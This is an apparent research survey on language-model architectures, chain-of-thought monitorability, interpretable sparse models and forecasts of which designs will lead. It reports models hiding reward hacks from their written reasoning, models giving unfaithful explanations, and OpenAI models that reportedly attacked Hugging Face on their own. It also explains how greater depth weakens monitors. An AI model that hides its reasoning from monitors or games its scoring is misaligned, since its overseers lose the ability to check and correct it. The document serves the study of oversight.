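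Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability. They gave a monitor the written output of DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4 and asked, for example, whether a change to the prompt had affected the model's reasoning, or which method the model had used to solve a problem. The two models were about equally monitorable. DiffusionGemma writes shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder, so the comparison may understate how readable its reasoning is. However, its answers in these tests ran over many canvases, and it reasons from left to right between canvases, so the tests give less information about reasoning within a single canvas. They also provided no evidence on whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour by DiffusionGemma, because it never misbehaved in the one public dataset designed to reveal this.

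The researchers warn that future models may be much less transparent. DiffusionGemma builds its soft guesses from token vectors, which keeps them close to words. A different design, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, could remove that connection.

Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth whatever these tests find, because its soft guesses are not tokens. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that interpreting hidden vectors can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow. But a developer could use both approaches, first applying the rule to identify a worrying design before training, then running tests like those on DiffusionGemma to see whether the concern is justified for the finished model.

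### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Safety researchers were alarmed when The Information reported on September 1, 2026 that Astra used looping. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

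Much of the concern was about what might follow Astra. Several experts told Kahn that other companies were likely to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. 吕's *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a similar view from Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. Shlegeris wasn't sure that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but thought that many more loops would make models impossible to monitor. The researchers had also recently seen why readable reasoning was useful. In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

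Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim explains that this is somewhat reassuring because GPT-4 couldn't do much in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning.

But OpenAI has not published the method behind the comparison, and the Gemma figures show how much the result can depend on the method. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Whatever the figure, even a small step was too much for the critics who wanted a firm norm that developers never give up monitorability for performance.

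Astra's system card, published on September 3, reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. It is still unclear how much of the decrease comes from the architecture.

### Why monitorability is falling

In the same reply, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study that Pachocki co-wrote, describes some of those reasons. It uses two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down. This improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. The second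 is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about how it writes its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase it. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

Both measures rose in Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. As recently as March, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A modest increase in depth can't easily explain such a large rise, so training probably contributed more.

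The change in unwritten reasoning is more ambiguous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. Looping could account for part of the difference, but so could contamination, since AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems during training.

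OpenAI's researchers attribute Astra's lower monitorability mainly to its greater intelligence. Mowshowitz objects that monitorability fell too far to fit earlier trends and that some other cause must have contributed. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth having a significant effect. Settling this would require the ablation described earlier, which compares Astra with and without loops.

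The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence from several models that links lower perplexity to better reasoning without a chain of thought, and argues that looping can add to the effect. If that is right, monitorability would be falling even if every developer kept the standard transformer, and looping could make it fall faster.

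Training alone can make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experiment in which the training process also evaluated the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks (cases where the model gamed its scoring instead of doing the task) that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the share stayed about the same.

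The trend also appears beyond one company's tests. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on the institute's own pre-release testing, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

### Was written reasoning ever reliable?

Losing the chain of thought is a concern only if it is informative. It is certainly an incomplete record. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

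How much this matters depends on the task. When a model can answer a question in one pass, its written reasoning may do little more than justify a choice it has already made. If the problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text must contain at least part of the real calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies of models that could succeed only by reasoning in writing. Those models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor, even when researchers were looking for cases where monitoring would fail.

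Greater depth therefore weakens monitoring, because some problems that required written reasoning no longer do. Better text prediction adds no layers, but it has a similar effect to looping because a more capable model gets more done in each pass.

The argument from depth implies that a model must write down calculations too long for one pass, but a motive may take so little calculation that the model doesn't need to write it down. Even on a hard problem, a chain of thought can therefore show accurately how the model solved it but leave out some of the reasons the model acted as it did.

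### What developers could disclose or give up

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and elsewhere, recommends that developers invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods and consider how their design decisions affect it. Pachocki was a co-author. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice, such a report becomes a filing to the AI Office.

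The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns in an issue brief that technical and commercial pressures could end developers' ability to monitor a model's reasoning through its chain of thought. It recommends more research and standards for measuring monitorability, but treats monitorability as one consideration among many. For example, rewarding a model for sound reasoning steps might make it safer, even if that training also made its chain of thought less trustworthy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that models still need to reason in writing.

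Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would replace such general commitments with regular disclosure. Each company would report the range of opaque serial depths across its most capable models, including unreleased prototypes. These are the general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. An outside evaluator would verify the report, perhaps without seeing the architecture, since interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements might be enough. Companies could make their figures comparable by expressing them as multiples of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way.

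Companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. Finally, each would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood acknowledges that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property.

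Verified figures of this kind would have made the argument over Astra much easier to resolve. Outsiders had an anonymous source's account and a single sentence from Pachocki about depth. But depth figures alone would miss the causes OpenAI found in training. Redwood therefore suggests also tracking how well models perform without a chain of thought compared with their overall ability. If a new method improves performance without a chain of thought much more than past progress would predict, it probably makes hidden reasoning easier.

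Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from building a deeper model. Mowshowitz favours going further, with binding rules if necessary, to prevent a race in which each company gives up some monitorability to keep up with the others. The options differ mainly in how much they would disadvantage a developer whose competitors don't adopt them.

| Option | What the developer gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
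| Consider monitorability in design decisions | Very little | Outsiders can't tell whether it affects any decision |
| Report verified depth and test results | Some trade secrets and staff time | Doesn't prevent deeper models |
| Accept a voluntary limit on depth | Any performance that extra depth would bring | Competitors can ignore it |
| Follow a legal limit on depth | The same performance, but so do competitors under the same law | Needs a common way to calculate depth and agreement between countries |

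Limiting hidden reasoning would sacrifice whatever performance it adds, and the evidence so far on the size of that gain comes from small models. The billion-parameter full-bandwidth transformers described earlier did about as well as standard models trained on 1.5 times as much text. A company could plausibly make up for a loss of that size in other ways, but the gain might be larger in bigger models or after reinforcement learning. Engels and colleagues see pressures both toward and away from hidden reasoning. Writing only tokens discards most of the information in a hidden vector, which gives developers a reason to stop relying on text. But pre-training on human writing makes models good at reasoning in language, and moving away from that would probably take a lot of further training.

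Further training may also recover some of the lost monitorability without changing the architecture. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward requires no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose chains of thought had become less informative. In models without such damage, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. However, it does not reduce a model's depth, so a model that can solve a problem in a single pass still doesn't need to write the solution down.

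## Can a model be built to be easier to interpret?

Most interpretability tools analyze a network after training. Some research groups instead change the architecture or the training to produce models that are easier to interpret than ordinary ones. However, the designs that reveal the most about a network's workings also cost the most to train and run.

### Why one neuron has several meanings

A single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

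Suppose a network must represent three concepts in a vector with only two entries. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, the network takes the dot product of the vector with that concept's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, so nothing is lost. If the first two are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts appear at half strength. Packing concepts this way works well when they rarely occur together. But the first entry helps represent all three concepts and the second helps represent two, so neither entry has a meaning of its own.

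Neurons may be more useful than this account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a computation in an ordinary model takes as few feed-forward neurons as sparse autoencoder features. However, a short list of neurons only helps if someone can tell what each one does.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, whereas in a mixture of experts nearly all of them are.

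Each neuron has so few connections that it can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many entries.

The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model had to track whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activity. The program required a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

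### A circuit that closes a string

One of these circuits determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. It has just 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections.

In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last position is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

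The table works through this with made-up numbers for the text print("hello, split into three tokens, with a query of 1.

| Token | Key: is it an opening mark? | Exponential of query × key | Attention weight | Value: which type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (" | 4 | 54.6 | 0.96 | +1 |
| hello | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.96, and a positive output raises the score of the double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the output would be −0.96 and the model would predict a single mark. In a string of 50 tokens, the attention weight on the opening mark falls to about 0.53, but the output's sign stays the same, so the model still predicts the correct mark.

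A second circuit, which counts brackets, shows that such an explanation can predict mistakes. The model detects whether it is inside a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text and comparing the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, so the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They could also make the model err by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

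These were among the simplest circuits, and each took a researcher about a day. The four main components of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

### Do the small circuits reflect what the model does?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, with a less consistent advantage on a third. But Drori also used the pruning program to search for a circuit that performed an absurd task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes.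 By removing the right parts, pruning can apparently assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The examples used for pruning always paired people of different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first person named or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability, so they had captured the wrong rule.

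Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training itself is at fault. Drori also switched removed parts off completely, while OpenAI replaced them with average values, so Drori's circuits may have been less faithful. Even so, the 16-fold figure measures how small a working circuit can be, and the mechanism the model uses may differ in size. The bracket circuit is stronger evidence because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

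In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual feed-forward weights without pruning the model. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested each rule on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
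|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule describing when they matter. The rules that do exist mostly concern one or two neighbouring tokens, and they don't explain what a weight computes.

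### A sparse model for testing other tools

Researchers usually can't check whether a sparse autoencoder has found a model's real features, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, introduced a model meant to supply the answers. It has five layers of width 256 and learned from short children's stories. Its weights are ordinary, but each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons and only the eight most active ones contribute to the output:

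output = V_out · TopK(max(0, V_in x))

So the output is a sum of eight known vectors. To measure how understandable the neurons are, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates a neuron, then predict from the description whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached 67%, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity rather than width.

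Circuits in this model are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Removing those neurons still leaves a fifth of the original probability, so other parts of the network also contribute.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They compared each real neuron's output vector with the closest one each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder has to reproduce how the layer turns its input into its output, whereas the autoencoder only has to reproduce the output, which it can do with features that don't match the real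 neurons. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well and still give a misleading list of features, even under favourable conditions.

The group also created superposition deliberately by training a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each sparse neuron's activity was spread mostly across about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". This shows that compression can produce such neurons, which fits the theory that dense networks are compressed versions of wider, sparser ones. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them in the same way.

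### Making only the last step readable

A cheaper approach keeps an ordinary transformer and changes how it turns its final vector into a prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this in Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. An extra layer splits the final vector into three parts, so the score of a token y is also a sum of three parts:

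score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's vector for the token. The vector k combines more than 33,000 labelled concepts, u combines concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. A "medicine" concept that would add 2.5 to the score of "doctor" at full strength adds exactly 2.0 when it is active at 0.8.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments, the penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. Concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of a typical score, but that includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber labelled ones three to one. Control was weaker at first. After the initial training, naming a concept in the prompt gave better overall results than activating it directly, and about a third of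 the concepts tested never responded. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on such interventions at a later stage.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, also changed the last step. Their models build each prediction from a few learned prototypes. Each prototype stays close to a group of training examples, so a user can trace an answer back to similar text. For models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching dense models.

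Both designs leave the layers below as dense as before. They can show that a medical concept raised the score of "doctor", but not how the network computed that the concept applied.

### Is the cost worth paying?

| Design | What becomes easier to read | Largest scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Whole circuits, down to single weights | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for equal ability |
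| Sparse Transformer | Feed-forward neurons | About 21 million feed-forward parameters | Eight times as many feed-forward neurons for equal loss |
| Prototype model | Last step | 1.6 billion parameters | Up to 2.5 points of accuracy |
| Steerling-8B | Last step | 8 billion parameters | A small increase in loss |

Much of the inefficiency of weight-sparse models comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks, so the chip can't simply skip them. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight to the right place. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency.

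Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowers its loss and makes its circuits smaller. But the OpenAI team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a drawback the team accepts to get clean circuits.

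The objection that these models can't compete is therefore correct, but they could still help explain models that do. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with simple maps called bridges that translate activity between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

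Gao and colleagues also suggest building a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and looking for the same circuits in larger dense models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. At the current efficiency of sparse training, an equivalent sparse model would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, a training run only the largest developers could afford.

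A less demanding option is to explain only the behaviour that matters most. A developer could train a bridged sparse model just on situations involving deception or refusal, and use it to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would learn little from such a model about deception in situations unlike its training examples. The circuits involved may also be much larger. In a comment on leogao's (2025) post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which announced the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could be extended to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

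A sparse model could also do a narrow, critical job itself. A small model costs so little to run that even a hundredfold increase in that cost might be acceptable if engineers could then inspect every step. So far, though, researchers have tested these models on snippets of Python and children's stories, not on jobs where a mistake would be serious.

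## Which architecture is likely to dominate the next few years?

The best models at the end of 2028 will probably still be transformers in a broad sense. The chance that they will have attention in every layer is close to 50%, because several developers have already replaced most of the attention layers in their models with recurrent ones. Most published forecasts address only whether the transformer will survive.

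### What counts as a transformer

The best-known forecast is a bet between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Otherwise, Rush wins.

Neither the bet nor Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on it, defines "Transformer-like". One trader asked Rush whether mixtures of experts count and reported that they do, as long as the experts are transformers. The experts in current models are only feed-forward blocks rather than full transformers, but the same layers also contain attention, so Rush would presumably accept these models.

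Hybrids are hard to classify. Kimi K3 has attention in only about a quarter of its layers, and no layer marks token positions any more, as Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). There is no sharp boundary between attention and recurrence, because a linear recurrent layer is itself a form of attention without the softmax.

The Manifold question *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* uses a stricter definition. A design counts as new only if it contains no transformer or combines one with other components in a significant way. Mixtures of experts don't qualify, but diffusion language models do. The table applies both definitions to some current designs. Most of the entries are judgements, since nobody has ruled on these models.

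| Model | Design | Transformer-like? | New by the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Mixture of experts with sparse attention | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reportedly a partly looped transformer | Yes | Probably not |
| DiffusionGemma | Transformer that refines blocks of text | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Hybrid, three quarters recurrent | Probably | Probably |
| Falcon Mamba | Recurrent layers only | No | Yes |

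Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Kimi K3 and still disagree about whether the transformer had been replaced.

If hybrids count as transformers, Frankle has almost certainly won. If they don't, the result depends on which models lead. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling reports that on July 16, K3 became the first open model to beat every closed one on WebDev Arena, a blind coding comparison. But the bet concerns most language tasks, and the leading closed models have secret designs. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, guessed in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that there was about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models had recurrent layers. If he meant exactly one, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best, the chance that a hybrid leads is about one in six. Frankle would probably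 win on this reading too, though neither side could prove it from public information.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus have considered the same bet in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), a question by will_aldred and elifland. Two Manifold markets extend a year further. The creator of *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* decides how it resolves, and *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* also covers images and time series.

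| Question | Source | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Will transformers lead on January 1, 2027? | Metaculus | 72% (October 2024), 90% (February 2025), 98% (November 2025) |
| Will Frankle win the bet? | Manifold | 56% (August 2025), 64% (April 2026) |
| Will the best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 be transformer-like? | Manifold | 63% (October 2025) |
| Will transformers lose their dominance before 2028? | Manifold | 15% (April 2026) |
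| Will a significantly better new architecture appear by 2027? | Manifold | 46% (August 2025) |

The difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap between 98% and 64%. Manifold's question also counts models that are transformer-like without strictly being transformers, so it should have the higher probability. A more likely explanation is that Manifold traders have little reason to tie up play money for months to correct a price. Participation was also low, with 19 forecasters on Metaculus and only a handful of traders in each of the three markets in the lower rows, so these numbers are better evidence of how widely opinions vary than of what will happen.

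### Why attention is hard to displace

The transformer first succeeded because it ran well on chips suited to large matrix multiplications, and nearly a decade of software now adds to that advantage. Lambert called open-source support for new architectures "horrific" and expected the tools for Gated DeltaNet models to need another three to six months of work. Developers also have to relearn how to turn a raw model into an assistant, as Olmo Hybrid's uneven results after post-training showed. These problems are temporary, because each developer that releases a hybrid solves some of them for the next one.

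The risk of a failed training run is a more lasting obstacle, because small trials don't always predict how a large model will turn out. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese article on the search for new architectures, describes the largest runs as experiments with a sample of one. A trader on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet on transformers for this reason, expecting that laboratories would not fund runs that large for a new design.

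Moonshot AI did spend that much on K3, but it had first tried the design in Kimi Linear, a much smaller hybrid that it released earlier. Alibaba also previewed the design of Qwen3.5 with Qwen3-Next. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives Moonshot's estimate that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, although this figure combines the effects of the new layers, sparser experts, better data and better training methods.

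Developers can also avoid a full training run by converting a trained transformer. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual steps. Engineers first train each new linear layer to imitate the attention layer it replaces. They then train the whole model to match the original's predictions, and often continue with ordinary training on more text. To build a hybrid, they must also choose which layers keep full attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this as a search over all possible combinations. Keeping full attention in eight of 32 layers allows about 10.5 million, and each needs further training before anyone can evaluate it.

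Converting a trained transformer to another architecture can be very cheap. VentureBeat's *Attention ISN'T all you need?!* reports that Manifest AI spent $4,000 training Brumby-14B, a variant of Qwen3 that replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism, and that the model performs about as well as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The $4,000 doesn't include the cost of training the transformer it started from.

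*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Gervais, 2026) compares such conversions with a simple baseline. Gervais limited the original transformers to a sliding window plus "sinks", a few tokens at the start of the text that always stay visible. Without any further training, these models did as well as or better than models converted to linear attention, and they scored two to ten times as high on tests of finding facts in long texts. This casts doubt on conversions that use little retraining, but it doesn't show that recurrent layers are inferior. Gervais expects linear attention to need training from scratch, or far more retraining, to match the baseline, and K3 and Olmo Hybrid had their recurrent layers from the start.

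Conversion therefore makes new designs less risky to try, because a developer can go back to the original model if the new layers perform poorly. But it also keeps the transformer as the starting point.

### What could push developers to change

The oldest argument for replacing attention is that it needs too much memory and compute for long contexts, and this argument has become weaker. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses attention in every layer but needs less than a gigabyte of long-range cache for a million tokens. Recurrent layers should now be compared with that design rather than with the attention of 2017.

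Reinforcement learning could matter more, because the model has to write its answers token by token and the transformer loses much of its advantage in parallel training. Suppose a recurrent design triples the time for initial training but halves the time for reinforcement learning because the model writes less. If reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of the transformer's total training time, the recurrent design takes 2.75 times as long overall. If it makes up four fifths, the two designs take equally long, and above that share the recurrent design is faster.

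The break-even point also depends on how well engineers can parallelise the new design. If initial training took only 28% longer, as the full-bandwidth transformer's average of 1.28 passes per batch suggests, the new design would break even once reinforcement learning made up 36% of training time. Developers don't publish this share, and the assumption that answers would take half as long is only illustrative. But a design that was uneconomical in 2020 could become attractive without improving, because reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training time.

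A Manifold trader who had bet against Frankle drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. The trader sold the position, expecting researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. More reinforcement learning could both make recurrence more valuable and give researchers something other than architectures to improve.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment, is another possible reason to change architectures. Most current models keep their weights fixed in use, so anything new has to stay in their context or in files they can read. Networks such as Titans update a memory as they read, but so far only at a small scale. For now, models can get much of the same benefit from notes in ordinary text, which people can read, unlike changes to a model's weights.

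AI systems may also find designs that people have missed. Dubach argues this in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, citing AlphaEvolve, a Google system whose discoveries sped up part of Gemini's software. Those discoveries improved existing code rather than producing a new architecture. An automated search can propose and test thousands of small networks, which greatly lowers the cost of exploring ideas, but the final training run remains just as expensive and uncertain.

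### Where the transformer's inventors stand

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and an early developer of mixtures of experts, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that Shazeer would lead architecture research, according to 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026).

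Shazeer will both explore new architectures at OpenAI and keep developing the existing one, according to a report relayed by 龙 in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*. The job therefore seems broader than 字母榜 suggests in interpreting the appointment as the start of a search for the transformer's successor. Shazeer had given no public reason for the move, as Kahn noted in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026). The hire is good evidence that OpenAI considers architecture worth a great deal of money, but not of which design it expects to win. The same applies to Ashish Vaswani, another of the transformer's inventors, whose team at Essential AI joined Nvidia, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

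Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bets that there is another architecture to find that would be as large a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. He thinks AI models can now help look for it. Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on scale, quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and adds that Altman didn't claim to have found one.

Other inventors of the transformer disagree with one another in public. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced a light-hearted May debate between Lukasz Kaiser and three opponents, including Llion Jones, now at Sakana AI. Pathway was not a neutral host, since it is developing an architecture meant to succeed the transformer. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), Jones had argued in January that the transformer was more a feat of engineering than of architecture,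 and that real breakthroughs will need research without a fixed plan. If Jones is right, a company that needs its next model to succeed is unlikely to make such a breakthrough.

### Four outcomes by the end of 2028

The likelihoods below are subjective estimates for the most capable public model at the end of 2028. The outcomes in the first, second and fourth rows are mutually exclusive, and their likelihoods add up to 100%. Looping can occur with any of them, so it has a separate estimate.

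| Outcome | Likelihood | Public signs to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer, with cheaper parts | 45% | The next large models from DeepSeek and MiniMax keep sparse attention |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers | 45% | Z.ai's next flagship is a hybrid, or a leading closed developer confirms using one |
| Looped layers, in any of these designs | 55% | OpenAI publishes Astra's design, or a large open model adopts loops |
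| Clean break, with no attention layers | 10% | Outside tests confirm that a large model without attention matches transformers at recall |

The signs are easy to check for open models because the files that come with the weights list the layer types. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had catalogued 102 models by September 5, with a tool for comparing any two. For closed models, outsiders depend on leaks, prices and what the developers disclose.

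Developers can introduce more efficient attention one part at a time, and it avoids the rounding problems that recurrent states caused for Olmo Hybrid. This assessment could change if a developer trained a sparse-attention model and a hybrid, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, on the same data. If the hybrid reached the same results with much less compute, staying with attention would be hard to justify.

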